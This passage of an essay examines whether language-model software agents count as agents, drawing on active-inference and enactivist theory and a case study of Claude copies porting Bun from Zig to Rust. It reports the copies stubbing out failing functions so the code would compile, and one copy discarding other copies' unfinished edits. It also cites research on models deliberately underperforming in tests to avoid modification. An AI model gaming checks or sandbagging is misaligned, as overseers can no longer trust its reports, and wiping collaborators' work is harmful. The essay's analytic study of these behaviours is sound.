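Kulveit and colleagues argued in 2023 that this difference is mostly one of degree. People carry out plans that a model has written, and other programs take its text as input. Some of the effects are described in text on the internet, and developers may train the next model on that text. At the time, they trained a new model about once a year and fed little of this information back into it. Kulveit and colleagues concluded that language models fit active inference except for this gap between acting and perceiving the results.

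They expected the gap to close soon. New models could train on the outputs of older ones, developers could train a model on its conversations with users, or a model's weights could change continuously during use. They predicted that a closed loop would make models more agent-like and lead the models to change the world to match their predictions.

The software agents of 2026 have a faster feedback loop between action and perception. An agent that edits a program, runs it and reads the error message perceives the effect of its action almost at once, although its weights don't change. In 2023, Kulveit and colleagues counted feedback within a conversation as only a minimal version of this loop. Agents now use such feedback to carry out long projects, so "passive" no longer describes how these systems behave.

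Most of a language model's training consists of predicting text that people wrote. But Barandiaran and Almendros describe later stages in which developers have the model produce its own chains of reasoning and reward the better ones. A model trained this way has learned something from the results of its own outputs, though nearly all of those outputs are text and none of them keeps the model alive.

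Letting models observe the results of their actions has not confirmed the other half of the prediction. An agent that edits a program until it passes a test changes the world to fit a target, but the target comes from its instructions. A model that made its surroundings easier to predict without being asked would be better evidence.

### Individuality, norms and control

Barandiaran and Almendros's subtitle, *On the mode of existence of Large Language Models*, echoes Simondon, and they cite him on the need to find the right category for a technical system. They define an agent by three conditions, using the example of a bacterium that swims towards sugar:

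- **Individuality:** the system produces or at least sustains itself. The bacterium's metabolism makes its own parts and its membrane.
- **Normativity:** its own make-up determines what is good or bad for it. Sugar feeds the bacterium and poison breaks it down.
- **Interactional asymmetry:** the system is the source of its dealings with its surroundings. A patient whom a nurse turns over in bed may benefit from the movement but does not perform it.

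They find that a language model fails the first two conditions. People build, run and repair it, and nothing it writes puts it at risk. Its norms come from the error measure that developers use in training, which is external to its operation. It partly fails the third condition, because a prompt starts the process and the model then produces its reply passively. Yet each token changes which tokens are likely to follow, and memory, tools and planning give the model more control over the direction it takes.

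"Transforming Agency" calls a chatbot an "interlocutor automaton" and a library that talks. A chatbot produces text with the structure of purposeful writing because it was trained on text that people wrote for a purpose.

They reached this verdict in 2024 and published it in a journal in 2025. One of its premises, that language models were still far behind people on tests of agents, is out of date. They also thought it too early to say whether models could even operate as if they were agents. They gave the example of a system that gets 98% of a recipe right but may still put a mixture of eggshells, salt and flour in the fridge, because errors build up when no person is there to catch them.

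Errors compound over a long task if nobody checks the work. At 98% reliability per step, a 50-step task succeeds 36% of the time, and a 500-step task succeeds about once in 24,000 attempts. If tests catch 19 of every 20 errors and the system repairs them, the 500-step task succeeds about 61% of the time. Negative feedback makes long tasks possible for an unreliable system, and software provides a lot of it because a computer can test a program automatically.

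The rest of their verdict doesn't depend on how well the systems perform. They grant that language models with the right extensions may already count as "autonomous agents" if the term means only automatic systems that are efficient at a series of tasks.

But their first condition doesn't require a metabolism. Like others in the enactive school, they accept that a self-sustaining network of habits can also make something an individual. A software agent that wrote notes and strengthened them by following them might begin to build such a network.

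Gardner and Baulin made a similar distinction in September 2025. They call a system "agentic" if it gives the impression of pursuing goals, and "agential" if it produces and maintains itself, which arguably only organisms do so far. They put software agents in the first group and argue that words such as "beliefs" and "planning" add nothing to the mathematics of what a neural network does. That is true, but it doesn't rule out planning in a neural network, because people plan even though such words add nothing to the chemistry of a brain.

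### Levin's position

Levin has repeatedly declined to treat AI systems as a separate kind of thing, but he has not said that language models are agents. In his April 2024 essay *The Space Of Possible Minds*, he calls them "chimeras", trained on what people have created. In the September 2026 version of *Ingressing Minds*, he says that living things have no monopoly on the patterns he believes shape minds. He also considers traditional computational accounts of cognition insufficient, so he isn't claiming that running the right program is enough.

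In the Thought Economics interview, Levin says that people need criteria for recognising a mind before they argue about AI. He imagines a shiny metal visitor on wheels that rolls out of a spaceship and hands its host a poem. He thinks nobody has a proper answer to what would entitle the host to turn it into a vacuum cleaner. He suggests that someone choosing a companion for life on Mars would not care about its genome or organs, and might care most about whether it shared their larger goals.

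He also warns against relying on a language model's statements about itself. Developers train models to deny having minds, and he doesn't know how closely a model's words match whatever goes on inside it. The warning is sensible and applies equally to a model's claims to have feelings.

Levin's reason for suspecting that AI models have hidden abilities is weaker. He argues that if a six-line sorting program does things that nobody put into it, a model with a trillion parameters may do far more. But the sorting programs' behaviour follows from their rules. A large model may well have surprising abilities, but the sorting study gives no evidence of them, so researchers have to look for them in the model itself.

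### Measuring goal-directedness

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a model's abilities from how fully it uses them to pursue a given goal. Suppose a model can pick the taller of two blocks 90% of the time and stack them correctly 90% of the time. If the two skills are independent, it should complete the combined task about 81% of the time. If it succeeds only 60% of the time, it isn't fully using its abilities, and the shortfall measures its lack of goal-directedness.

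"Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models" (2025) reports that most of the models it tested from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI were not fully goal-directed on four main tasks. The models date from early 2025 or before, so the finding doesn't describe those of late 2026. The method is still useful because it measures how fully a model uses its abilities to pursue a goal, separately from how capable the model is. A weak model that tries everything it can scores higher than a strong one that stops early. But since the experimenter supplies the goal, a high score doesn't show that a model has goals of its own.

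Behaviour can also mislead about a system's goals. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) argues that a capable system with the wrong goal may act helpfully because helpfulness serves that goal. It also mentions models that underperform in tests, arguably to avoid being modified. The paper therefore examines a model's internal representations as well as its behaviour, and describes the work as a first step.

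*General agents contain world models* (2025), by Jonathan Richens and his co-authors, proves that any sufficiently capable agent that can pursue a wide enough range of goals must have learned a model of its world. The paper also gives a procedure for recovering that model from the agent.

An agent's choices can reveal such a model without anyone asking what it believes. Suppose pulling a lever opens a door 70% of the time, and an agent will pull it ten times. The agent must choose between two goals: the door opens at most six times, or it opens more than six times. A capable agent chooses "more than six", which has a 65% chance. If the cutoff is seven, it chooses "at most seven", which has a 62% chance. This switch shows that the agent treats the probability of the door opening as about 70%. With a thousand pulls, the estimate would be much more precise.

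*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their world and agents whose choices are partly random. This brings the result closer to real software agents, which can't read every file at once and usually pick tokens with some randomness.

A model of this kind has to contain information about the consequences of different actions, so it is far more demanding than the model a doorstop has under Virgo and colleagues' theorem. Friston and his colleagues had said that an unexplainable neural network lacks a precise world model. This result makes that claim hard to maintain for any network that is general and capable enough.

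But the theorem does not show that every system with a world model is an agent. A weather simulation contains a detailed model of the world but pursues no goals. The theorem also does not show that an agent uses its model to compare possible futures. An enormous table listing the best action for every goal and situation would produce the same choices as a planner, so the procedure would recover the same model from it. By Friston's grades of behaviour, such a system is merely reactive. To tell whether a network plans or works like such a table, researchers have to study how it arrives at its choices.

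### Software built on active inference

Some programs have the parts Friston's theory requires because their designers built them in. *AXIOM* (2025) describes one that learns video games from pixels. One part divides the picture into objects and adds new ones as they appear. Another learns typical kinds of motion, such as falling, sliding and bouncing. A third learns how objects affect one another, depending on the player's actions and the rewards that follow. The program updates its beliefs after every frame, and its designers test it on games limited to 10,000 interactions each.

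Pezzulo and colleagues' complaint does not apply to AXIOM within the small world of a game, because AXIOM learns by acting. AXIOM also models objects explicitly, so an engineer can check its predictions far more easily than a language model's. But it still has no norms of its own, because the game's designers decide what earns a reward, and losing does it no harm.

*The two conceptions of Active Inference* points out that "active inference" refers both to a way of building intelligent systems and to a theory of what agents are. AXIOM was deliberately built this way, but whether it is an agent depends on the theory. A language model could fit the theory even though nobody built it this way.

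So far, the systems that best fit the theory have not been the most capable agents. In March 2026, de Vries wrote that systems based on language models rival or exceed experts at writing code and processing documents, while a team of toddlers would likely beat the world's best humanoid robot footballers. He thinks active inference could help robots catch up because it suits machines with little time and power, but he presents no comparisons with other methods.

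### The port of Bun

In May 2026, software agents supervised by one engineer rewrote Bun, a tool that runs JavaScript programs. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Jarred Sumner, who created the tool, used a pre-release version of Anthropic's language model Claude Fable 5 to move Bun's 535,496 lines of code from the language Zig to Rust, which prevents many memory errors. The work took 11 days. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner.

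Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate one language into the other, and Claude wrote up the results as a guide. He tried the method on three files before starting on all 1,448. He then ran about 50 automated workflows, with up to 64 copies of Claude working at once. Typically one copy wrote code, two others looked for faults in it, and a fourth fixed them.

The first full draft didn't run. The compiler, which turns code into a working program, reported about 16,000 errors, and the copies divided them up. They then worked through Bun's existing tests, which make over a million checks. In two days the number of test files with failures fell from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the new version once every test passed. People later found 19 new faults, which the team has fixed. The work would have cost about $165,000 at list prices, and Sumner estimates that three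 engineers would have needed a year.

The table applies the main standards to the group of copies at work, unless it says otherwise.

| Standard | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Negative feedback | Meets it | Errors and failed tests led to edits that removed them |
| Free-energy principle | Meets it, if stones do | It covers anything that lasts |
| Temporal depth | Meets it | Copies forecast faults and chose different code |
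| Intentional behaviour, in Friston's sense | No verdict | Nobody has shown how the model rules out dead ends |
| Persuadability | Near the human end | Written instructions changed what the copies did |
| Cognitive light cone | No verdict | The size of the goal depends on where one draws the boundary |
| Agent description predicts best | No verdict | Nobody compared it with a rival description |
| Full use of ability for the goal | Failed it at one stage | Copies took a shortcut although they could do the work |
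| Control of interaction | Partly meets it | They chose the edits, Sumner started and redirected them |
| Norms of its own | Fails | Sumner set the goal |
| Physical blanket, not a simulated one | Fails for the model | Its states interact only through processors |
| Self-production | Fails | People supply the chips, power and weights |

The verdict on temporal depth is based on faults that the compiler missed. In one case, the new code asked another program to close a data channel and then immediately released the memory the channel was using. A reviewing copy of Claude, which saw only the changed lines, pointed out that the other program would finish closing the channel later, when it would use memory that was no longer reserved and release it a second time. The correction kept the memory until the channel had closed. Without an error message to prompt it, the reviewer had predicted what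 the first version would do, and the copies chose a different one.

When Sumner told the copies to get every part of the program to compile, they removed the errors by replacing the functions that caused them with empty placeholders. The copies pursued error-free compiling and missed what Sumner wanted, much as a torpedo follows a decoy that makes the right noise. They later wrote the functions, which shows they were able to, so this is also the kind of shortfall that Everitt and colleagues measure. One could reply that the copies fully pursued the goal as Sumner had worded it.

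Sumner stopped this by adding a rule in plain English. Reviewers were to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, because a long excuse meant that the code was wrong. Within a few hours the placeholders stopped appearing. By Levin's standard, this is an effective way to change behaviour with little effort, and it worked without changing the weights. But Levin also requires that the system be persuaded by the reason. Sumner gave the rule and the reason together, so we can't tell from the result which one worked. An experimenter could find out by giving some copies the rule with a bad reason. Sumner also says he needed something stronger than "please" to stop the tests from using up the machine's memory, so he had the operating system enforce a limit.

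The size of the cognitive light cone depends on whether the boundary is drawn around one copy or the whole group. A single copy might be responsible for one file, while the group produced a million new lines over 11 days. No copy had to keep track of the whole project, much as no single cell stores the plan of a salamander's limb. But here someone outside the group did have the whole plan, and Sumner read the outputs on most days and changed the workflows when they went wrong.

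Sumner partly set even the boundaries between copies. Two minutes into the first full run, one copy used a command that sets aside all unfinished edits in a folder, including those made by other copies. Others ran commands that restored or erased edits. He banned these commands and divided the work among four separate folders.

He explains the division between writers and reviewers by saying that the Claude that wrote the code "wants the code to get accepted", while the reviewer wants to find faults. This description helped him design a process that worked. Because writer and reviewer had the same weights, it also places the goals in the running copies. One could equally predict, without mentioning wants, that a model that has just argued for some code will keep arguing for it. Comparing the two descriptions would require a case where they predict different results.

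Simondon required a living thing to revise the problem itself, which the copies never did. None of them decided that Bun would be better in another language or not worth porting. They did meet part of his test of meaning, because the translation guide changed how later copies read every file. The machine ran out of disk space and crashed several times, but this did not harm the weights.

The case later came closer to self-production. Claude Code, the program in which Sumner ran the workflows, runs on Bun and has used the Rust version since June 2026, so Claude has rebuilt part of the software through which it acts. Another program now searches Bun continuously for faults and sends them to Claude to repair, and people review the repairs. This resembles a closure of constraints, in which a system's activity maintains the structures that channel it. But the old version of Bun was not wearing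 out, and Claude does not replace the chips it runs on. People also had to decide to install the new version, whereas a cell uses the enzymes it makes without anyone's approval.
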